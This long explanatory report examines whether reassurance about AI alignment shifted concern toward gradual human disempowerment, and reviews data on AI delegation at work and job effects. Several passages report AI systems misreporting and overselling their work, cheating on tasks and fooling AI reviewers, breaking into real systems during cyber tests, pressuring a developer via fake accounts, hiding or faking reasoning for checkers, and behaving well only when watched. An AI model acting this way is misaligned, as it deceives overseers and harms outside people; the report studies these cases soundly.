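| Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character from among those the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | Seen only in an easy form; no new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces agents that seek power | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and hardly seen yet; no new figure |

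The misaligned characters so far had been easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. Hubinger thought their cruder behaviour, such as blackmail, came from fiction about AI. A more capable model could instead imitate what it expects a real superintelligence to do, which might include hiding its intentions well.

Training AI on long tasks poses a different danger. An AI that learns to run a business for years earns more reward if it acquires money and influence. If this training gives it long-term goals, it has a reason to behave well while people are watching, so that further training doesn't change those goals. Hubinger thought companies had done too little training of this kind for the problem to appear, but that they were clearly heading towards it.

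The midpoints of the 2024 estimates add up to about 42%, ignoring any overlap. With the new figure for pretraining and the other two unchanged, the total is about 38%. So someone could think current models are well aligned and still lower their estimate of the danger by only about a tenth.

### Moving on to the next problem

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at FAR AI and Redwood Research, went much further in a November 2025 post, arguing that developers were basically succeeding at making AI do what they intend. He described the models as really nice, somewhat naive, and like the world's smartest 12-year-old.

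Much of the post reinterprets worrying results. In one experiment, an AI stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information and covered it up. Garriga-Alonso thought the AI had read its managers' hints correctly, since clear instructions against such trades brought their rate close to zero. In another study, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its lies from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso also asked why models would suddenly start planning to take over when nobody had caught them doing so in their visible reasoning.

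He then suggested what to work on next, now that the classic worries needed less attention. His candidates included factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, and making sure that nobody becomes a permanent dictator. He also wrote that markets had been remarkably aligned so far, but that he feared their future effects, including gradual disempowerment. According to Transformer's early 2026 report *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

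Garriga-Alonso is a clear example of someone who gave more attention to gradual disempowerment because he felt reassured about alignment. But gradual disempowerment was one item on a fairly long list in no particular order, so the same reassurance could equally have led him to work on animal welfare. He later added a note calling one of his remarks naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

Others had also become much less worried. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

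### What happens to the share of risk

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of takeover and, if there is no takeover, a 20% chance of gradual disempowerment. The overall chance of gradual disempowerment is then 20% of the remaining 70%, or 14%. That is 32% of the combined 44% risk.

Good audit results then persuade the researcher to lower takeover to 10%. There are now 90 cases without a takeover, and disempowerment follows in 18. The total risk has fallen to 28 points, and disempowerment is 18 of them, or 64%. Its share has doubled, though the researcher has learned nothing about disempowerment itself. With *t* for the probability of takeover and *d* for the probability of disempowerment if there is no takeover:

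$$\text{share} = \frac{d(1-t)}{t + d(1-t)}$$

The effect is stronger when the estimated probability of takeover falls further. If we take the midpoints of Dalrymple's ranges, treat them as estimates of takeover alone, and keep the invented 20% for disempowerment, disempowerment's share of the total risk rises from 20% to 74%.

The calculation assumes that *d* stays the same, but there are reasons to think it would change. Well-aligned AI could lower *d* by giving leaders honest warnings, but people are also likely to hand more decisions to AI they trust, which would raise it. The share probably rises either way. If *d* fell by half, to 10%, the share would still rise from 32% to 47%. It would stay the same only if *d* fell to about 5%.

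The fall in the estimated probability of takeover is harder to justify. By Bayes' rule, going from 30% to 10% requires evidence that is almost four times as probable if there will be no takeover as if there will be one. The audits of 2025 are probably not that strong. Hubinger argues that the most dangerous kinds of model do not exist yet. If so, we should expect today's models to score well whether or not there will be a takeover. Garriga-Alonso expected alignment to carry over from each model to the next, because each can help supervise its successor, and someone who agrees can reasonably lower their estimate much more. Tests of present models can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how closely future models will resemble them.

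Disempowerment could also make up a larger share of the risk without being a higher priority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving much of the work until later, because it may be too late to respond to a takeover once it is apparent, while a slow loss of influence gives people time to understand it and perhaps to use powerful AI against it. Someone who accepts this argument could put disempowerment at 64% of the risk and still spend most of their time on takeover. The argument would not persuade people who think that, early in the process, humans will lose the ability to respond.

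### Whether the dates fit

The improvement on the audits cannot explain why Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper. They published it eight months before Sonnet 4.5 came out, and they argued in it that even aligned AI would not prevent disempowerment. The improvement also cannot explain much of the early response, because 80,000 Hours' profile, Duvenaud's essay and the conference version of the paper had all appeared by the end of July 2025.

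But some people felt reassured before any models had scored well on alignment tests. On 17–23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week*, on whether it was better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. One participant wrote that AI safety was starting to make real progress and that humanity would probably avoid extinction, but that gradual disempowerment seemed "extremely hard to mitigate, very important and pretty neglected". The participant suggested devoting perhaps 5–20% of the field's effort to problems beyond survival, up from an estimated 1–5%.

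This is almost exactly the reasoning in the calculation, and it appeared two months before Anthropic released Opus 4. The participant was also optimistic because progress looked less explosive than feared, and the models seemed less capable and less goal-directed in each step of their computation. Researchers might also be able to check that a model's written reasoning was honest.

The participant also wrote that the "passing grade" for alignment felt a bit easier than it had a year earlier. Reaching a really good future was as hard as before, and the participant explained, "I was just somewhat ignorant of risks from gradual disempowerment". The calculation reflects this person's increased optimism about takeover, but not the argument about disempowerment that was new to them.

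Another participant wrote that recent language models suggested alignment was easy and governance was hard. Their main fear, that governments or companies would use AI to lock in a dystopia, is closer to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment. Both participants were volunteers in an online debate, and many others in the thread were still more concerned about extinction. One critic told the first participant that no existing safety technique was nearly reliable enough for superintelligent AI, and that total disempowerment would also end in extinction. The first participant replied that extinction was only one possible result, but moved somewhat towards the critic's position.

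Transformer describes older reasons for calm. In 2019, prominent researchers were debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, because the leading systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models pick up an understanding of those values from the vast amounts of human writing they learn from. Progress has also been more gradual than some feared, so companies can correct mistakes from one version to the next instead of having to succeed on the first attempt.

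This background optimism fits the dates much better than the audits do, because it predates the paper and could have made readers more receptive to it. The audits could have strengthened the effect from about October 2025, in time for Garriga-Alonso's post and for the February 2026 summit, where respondents were roughly neutral about more resources for work on misaligned takeover. But optimism that built up over several years does not explain a rise in a single year well, unless something else, such as a well-argued paper, gave people something new to focus on.

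### The models people were using

Not everyone agreed with these descriptions of the models. Commenters on Garriga-Alonso's post argued at length about whether the models they used lied to them. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned document and received invented ones that matched what the commenter had hoped to find. Others thought this was ordinary error rather than dishonesty. Another commenter cited Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when instructed to report the problem instead.

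Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from spring 2026, is a much fuller statement of the dissent. Its author had mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often for long, difficult tasks with little supervision. The models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When the author asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. The author wrote that a human colleague who behaved this way would seem "pathologically dishonest".

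If the author then asked whether the model had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. An auditor that asked the purchasing assistant the same question might get an honest answer, and the judge might grade it well, but a manager who read only the weekly report would never find out about the steel.

The author also found that AI reviewers were surprisingly easy to fool. Some accepted work in which another model had cheated, occasionally even after the author had told them what kind of cheating to look for. Runs with cheating could look better to a reviewer than honest ones, because the model overstated what it had done. This is a problem for any method that uses one AI to grade another, though a judge that sees the whole record of an audit has more evidence than a reviewer that sees only the finished work.

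The author concedes that this is an unusual way to use AI, and that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming probably see less of this behaviour. That explains part of the gap between these experiences and Anthropic's descriptions of its models. The author thinks Anthropic also contributes to the gap by fitting its models too closely to its own measurements, and suspects that commercial incentives to understate problems may play a role.

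Leike and Redwood Research could both be right. A model can never resort to blackmail in the audits and still exaggerate what it has done, particularly if training rewards work that looks good to whoever grades it. The Redwood author did not think the models had coherent goals of their own or were deliberately sabotaging anything, and gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. They were much less hopeful about tasks where even experts disagree about what makes a good answer.

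Misalignment of this mild kind also makes gradual disempowerment more plausible. It resembles Christiano's 2019 story, in which institutions pursue what they can measure and lose track of what people want. It is also what Davidson needed for his improved version of the 2025 argument, where AI does not seek power but does not fully serve its users either. If a ministry's AI systems make every policy look successful, ministers can lose control without any system trying to take it from them. (The author warns that stronger versions of the same behaviour could lead to takeover as well.)

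### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It had happened in January 2026, the month in which Leike published his optimistic post.

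Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That search was very broad and included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so it doesn't show that the rate is one in 120 million. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000.

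The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These tests all ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so ordinary customers should see such behaviour much less often. But Mythos 5 was newer than the models Leike had praised, and it would still harm strangers to finish a task.

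Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models. Neither fault amounts to a plan to seize power. The company also agreed to give METR, an outside organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the break-ins.

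XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested. Leike had thought such detection played a minor part in 2025. If it now plays a large part, a dangerous model would score about as well as a safe one, and good audit results would be very weak evidence of safety.

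On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help. OpenAI's tests worked well in catching this behaviour, but such a model is hard to reconcile with Garriga-Alonso's view that models become well behaved more or less by default.

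In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed people described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or faked it to satisfy the people checking. These accounts can't show how many employees agree or how often the models misbehave. But if they are accurate, the "easy mode" that Leike described is ending, and models have become better at hiding misalignment, as Hubinger predicted. Hubinger had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

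### Why interest could continue

If these events persuaded someone to raise their estimate of takeover from 10% back to 30%, the share of disempowerment would fall from 64% to 32%. So if reassurance about alignment was the main reason for interest in gradual disempowerment, we should expect some of that interest to have moved back to takeover in the second half of 2026.

So far there is little evidence of this either way. CBS News published its long article on gradual disempowerment three weeks after OpenAI shelved its model, but reporters often start such pieces months in advance, and the incidents may have increased demand for stories about every kind of AI risk. The summit survey came before the companies disclosed any of the break-ins, so asking similar people the same questions now would be a much better test.

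Interest could also continue because the incidents raised people's estimates of how likely disempowerment is. Suppose the researcher decides that AI will go on exaggerating its successes and overstepping its instructions, and raises *d* from 20% to 30% while putting takeover back at 30%. Disempowerment's share of the combined risk then falls from 64% to 41% (21 points of 51), but its probability rises from 18% to 21%. Someone who chooses what to work on by share might go back to takeover, while someone who looks only at the probability of disempowerment would be more worried than before.

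Mills also reports a debate at the companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so would slow the handover of decisions to AI in the rest of the economy, since other firms couldn't use those models for tasks such as purchasing. It would also leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies, which is a reason to worry about power concentration instead.

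## Data on AI agents at work and how much people delegated to them

OpenAI and Anthropic released AI agents in the first half of 2025. On 23 January, five days before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, in February, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI's Codex, which does similar work, followed in May. Large companies had also begun to discuss agents. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, gives the examples of a healthcare agent that reconciles insurance claims and an insurer's agent that reads an application and quotes a price.

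These products came too late to inspire the January paper, but they clearly made its idea easier to picture. In October 2026, CBS News opened its article on gradual disempowerment with the new assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI kept releasing. A day later, EconoTimes covered the January paper and the MIT study together in *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), but cautioned that the evidence from workplaces was narrower than the paper's thesis. Whether agents also made the idea more likely to be true depends on what people delegated to them and whether people could take it back.

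### Handing over a task or working on it together

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Software sorts a sample of conversations by task and by how the user and Claude divided the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task. For example, a shop owner might ask for a finished newsletter and send it out, or a programmer might keep pasting in error messages until the code runs. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user works with Claude to learn something, improve a draft over several rounds or get feedback.

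Anthropic's (2025) report, published on 15 September 2025, was the first to cover businesses that use Claude through its API, which lets a company's own software send requests directly. According to *The Geography of AI*, a blog summary of the report, the automation rate was 77% for API customers and 50% for consumers. In chats, the share of conversations in which the user simply gave an instruction and took the result had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months.

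The gap between businesses and consumers is partly a result of how an API works. If a company's software sends Claude an invoice and gets back the amount and the due date, nobody has a conversation in which they could learn something or improve a draft. The data look the same whether or not a clerk checks the result afterwards. So the 77% is good evidence that firms hand over tasks, but little evidence of who makes the final decision.

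Delegation in chats also stopped rising. For its next report, Anthropic analysed a million consumer interactions and a million API calls from November 2025, according to iAfrica. It found that augmentation had edged back to just over half of chats, while automation still dominated API use. People may have become more cautious, but they may also have moved the work they wanted to delegate from chats to agents. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI.

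Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This pattern doesn't yet fit the idea that people delegate because they no longer understand the work, though most of these experts presumably learned their field before agents existed.

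Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research by independent groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, on roughly 250,000 conversations in Claude's chat and coding products. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations.

All these figures describe one company's customers, who are an unusual group. Armstrong and Shah point out that more than a third of Claude's use appears to be for computing and mathematical tasks, although only 3% of workers are in those occupations.

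### How many firms used AI, and what they got from it

Official surveys cover the rest of the economy, but their questions are simpler. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. By January 2026, about half of American workers reported using AI. The two figures are compatible because the Census Bureau's survey counts small and large firms equally, and an employee who uses a chatbot to tidy up an email may not count as using AI in production.

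Companies surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated that AI raised their productivity by only 1.8% in 2025. In a 2026 study of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Yotzov and colleagues, around 80% reported that AI had no measurable effect on their productivity or employment over three years.

This fits poorly with the argument in January's "Gradual Disempowerment" that firms will delegate to AI because those that refuse will lose to those that don't. A firm that gains almost nothing from AI puts little pressure on its rivals. Much of the adoption in 2025 must have had other causes, such as curiosity, fashion or the expectation that AI would soon be much better. These causes could still lead firms to delegate as much, but a firm that adopted AI because of fashion can drop it without going bankrupt.

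### The developers who thought they were faster

In July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial of AI coding tools. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

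The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was probably real, though its size is uncertain. The trial covered a few experts working on code they knew extremely well, which is where AI helps least.

The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more to the 2025 argument than the slowdown does. In that argument, competition rewards delegation, but these developers would happily have delegated more while getting less done. If experts can't tell whether a tool is speeding up their own work, a board of directors may not notice whether AI serves the company. People could then lose influence without getting the efficiency that was supposed to compensate them.

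METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers appeared to be 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because the study was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

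This is the closest the data comes to testing whether people can take work back from AI. The developers had a median of ten years' experience in open source, so most of them surely still knew how to program without AI. But they didn't want to, even for $50 an hour. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first study and thought the lower rate was part of the problem, which suggests that higher pay might have overcome the developers' reluctance.

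The study also shows that delegating work to AI can make its effects harder to measure. Researchers need some people to work without AI for comparison, and METR found this harder to arrange as the tools improved. A firm or government could have the same difficulty finding out what it would lose by taking a task back from AI.

### Disempowerment within a conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the largest attempt so far to look for disempowerment in real usage data. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the January 2025 paper. The other two were at Anthropic, which supplied the conversations.

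The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into thinking that the economy matters more than the forest, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

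A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It rated a conversation severe if, for example, the assistant had confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if a user systematically left moral judgements to the assistant. More than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a scale with only four steps.

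The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view and acted on it appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to report it. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be 76,000.

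These rates don't measure whether society is losing control to AI. The paper points out that a prisoner can be empowered in its sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values within it. So citizens who understood that the government no longer needed them would not count as disempowered, even though a society of such people is the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Delegation and this kind of disempowerment also occur in different kinds of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Handing Claude an entire programming project therefore affects these figures much less than repeatedly asking it how to answer a partner's messages.

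In submitted feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. These ratings support an assumption in Davidson's improved version of the 2025 argument, that customers prefer AI that flatters them. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The cause is unclear because the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed.

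### How far delegation went at Anthropic

The most extreme figures on delegation come from Anthropic, an AI company. Before Claude Code came out, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% by May 2026. In October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported 90%, citing the document Anthropic filed before its stock market listing.

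The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures how much code there is and not how good it is. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implied for research. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had at least doubled what a researcher could get done. A textbook formula gives an idea of the reasoning. If coding makes up a share *s* of a researcher's work, and the researcher goes on dividing their time in the same way, eight times as much code multiplies total output by

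$$8^{s}$$

which is 2 if coding is a third of the job and about 2.8 if it is half. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. (Claude checked the mathematics, but no second human did.)

Delegation to AI has begun to spread from coding to research, enough for Anthropic to start measuring it. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track the share of AI research and development that AI performs.

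In one experiment from April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and how to score the answers, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

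Anthropic still sees a large gap between people and Claude in choosing goals, though even there the gap may be closing. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A judge model rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researcher had room to do better in every case, the test doesn't measure how often Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

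Anthropic also gives the clearest statement of competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to develop AI. A company has reasons to tell investors that its plan is necessary as well as ambitious, but Anthropic is still giving the motive for delegation predicted in the 2025 argument.

Few workplaces resemble Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, employs people who are unusually keen on it, and sells software that can automatically test its own work. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for only about 4% of code changes on GitHub.

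### From doing the work to supervising it

The companies in the MIT study were much more like typical large employers. They were in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025.

Armstrong and Shah found that work was shifting from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Doctors checked notes that AI had written from recordings of appointments. Lawyers reviewed clauses that AI had found, and some customer service staff monitored a bot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. They compare this to what happened to machinists when computers began to control their milling machines. Some of the new jobs required skill and judgement, while others consisted of tedious checking. Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs.

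The companies often set firm limits on what AI could do. One technology company used a language model to sort and summarise customers' questions, but didn't let it write the answers because nobody could predict exactly what it would say. Older software sent a fixed reply to each type of question instead. After about a year of free experimentation with AI, finance chiefs began to ask what it was worth, and companies shelved some projects. Armstrong and Shah regard agents as an incremental change from earlier office automation, with people still overseeing most tasks, and conclude that employers have wide discretion over how AI affects work.

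If they are right, the pressure to delegate was still weak enough in 2025 for managers to resist it. But the researchers note that they studied established firms, which change slowly, and that any transformation might come from new competitors that organise work completely differently. According to the 2025 argument, cautious firms would lose to competitors like these. A study of existing firms would not detect this until the newcomers had begun to take their customers.

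Two less prominent findings fit the 2025 argument better. Some AI features arrived in software that companies already used, such as Salesforce, so neither the companies nor their workers chose to adopt them. And as more ready-made tools became available, companies relied less on building their own and felt less need for deep AI expertise. Such a company can cancel its subscription, but it may struggle to judge what the tool is doing or to replace it.

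People can also get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it. In an August 2026 position paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. These worries are plausible and familiar from aviation, but a position paper doesn't show how often these problems occur in offices.

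### Could people take the decisions back?

The data show that firms are delegating work to AI, and that in software they are delegating a lot of it very quickly. The evidence that competition forces them to do so is weaker because it comes mainly from AI companies. None of these figures shows that people have lost the power to take decisions back. We would expect Claude to write 90% of Anthropic's code whether the company's engineers were losing control of it or simply using a very good tool.

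A manager may lose this power because they no longer have the authority to overrule the AI, because they don't know enough to do the work without it, or because they can't afford to when competitors who use AI charge half as much. The developers in METR's second study had the authority and knowledge to work without AI, and the main obstacle was that they didn't want to.

Anthropic reports that over a year its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. The company takes this as a sign that Claude's work is improving, and it probably is, but engineers would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped checking its work. One employee described days when everything broke and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

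Some fairly simple measurements could separate these explanations:

| Measurement | If people can still take decisions back | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Slip deliberate mistakes into an agent's proposals | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers approve most of them |
| Compare output during AI outages from year to year | Work slows down, but staff can still do it | Work stops, and each outage does more damage than the last |
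| Follow firms that return a task to people | They bear a modest cost and carry on | They lose customers and hand the task back to AI |

Suppose a purchasing agent proposes 1,000 orders a month and the managers approve 990. The agent may be right 99% of the time, or the managers may have stopped reading the orders. An auditor could test this by adding 100 bad orders. If the managers reject 90 of them, they are still deciding what the firm buys, but if they reject only five, the agent is deciding, regardless of the company's rules.

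Outages would be an easy way to study how much people depend on AI, because AI services already fail now and then. But dependence alone wouldn't prove a loss of control. Most factories can't run without electricity, and people still decide what those factories make. AI agents choose between options, so researchers would also need to find choices by agents that people object to and can't change.

Even that would be evidence about firms rather than whole societies. A company that limits its agents may lose to competitors, but a government can set the same limit for every company and remove most of the disadvantage, at least within its borders. To show that a society could no longer take decisions back from AI agents, researchers would have to show that its government could no longer set such limits or that the limits never lasted.

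Some of the data could come from the AI companies. Anthropic has proposed regularly publishing figures on how well people can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do, and plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. For an earlier outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR extensive access to evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could help competitors. Data on how often engineers catch a planted mistake would be much less useful to a rival, so Anthropic would have less reason to withhold them.

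## Labour-market studies and the 2025 argument over job losses

In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured, the economy would grow at 10% a year and the budget would be balanced, while a fifth of people were out of work.

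Amodei also worried that job losses would weaken democracy. "The balance of power of democracy is premised on the average person having leverage," he said, meaning leverage from producing economic value. Kulveit and colleagues had described a very similar idea four months earlier, which they called implicit alignment, but Amodei put it in one sentence for a general audience. He also suggested a "token tax", a kind of remedy they had doubted, in which the government would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. The tax would replace some lost income but leave people dependent on the government.

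In the best-known reply, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that companies hire more people whenever they become more productive. Huang also accused Amodei of wanting Anthropic to be the only company building AI. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this and said he stood by his concerns about entry-level work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, had also criticised Amodei, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim*. Huang's argument holds when lower costs bring in many more customers and the firm needs people to serve them, but growth need not create jobs if AI can do the extra work.

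The press took up the warning quickly. ABC News' *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025) repeated the forecast for graduates about to look for work. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were listening, but that some companies that had acted early were already backtracking. Axios asked its own managers to explain why AI could not do a job before it would approve a new hire. A forecast that employers believe can therefore reduce hiring before the technology is good enough to justify it.

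The May article listed 6,000 layoffs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike as signs that the losses had begun. Large companies lay people off every year for many reasons, so such a list is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Several groups of economists were looking for better evidence.

### How economists measure exposure to AI

To find out whether AI is costing people jobs, researchers first have to decide which jobs it could affect. Many start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had people and the model GPT-4 rate these tasks. A task is directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built on the model. With *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> for the shares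 of an occupation's tasks in these two groups, a widely used score is:

$$\beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

If a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which four are directly exposed and two indirectly, the score is 0.5. Researchers rank occupations by this score, divide them into fifths, and compare what happens to employment in each.

A high score means only that AI could speed up the work. A firm whose bookkeepers work twice as fast may employ half as many, or it may take on more clients. The score also doesn't show whether anyone uses AI for the job. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that people used AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could do.

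The same report found that people in the most exposed jobs were better educated and better paid. Exposure therefore partly measures how much of a job is desk work, so anything else that hurts office workers can look like an effect of AI.

### What the studies compared

Denmark has unusually good data for this question because Statistics Denmark can send a survey to any worker's digital mailbox and link the answers to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used such data to compare how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Because the study compared changes, any pay gap that already existed between the two groups did not count as an effect. It found "precise zeros" and ruled out effects on pay or hours larger than 1%.

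A retitled 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, widened that margin to 2%. It covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Pay and hours didn't change measurably, even for people who used chatbots every day. But at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings.

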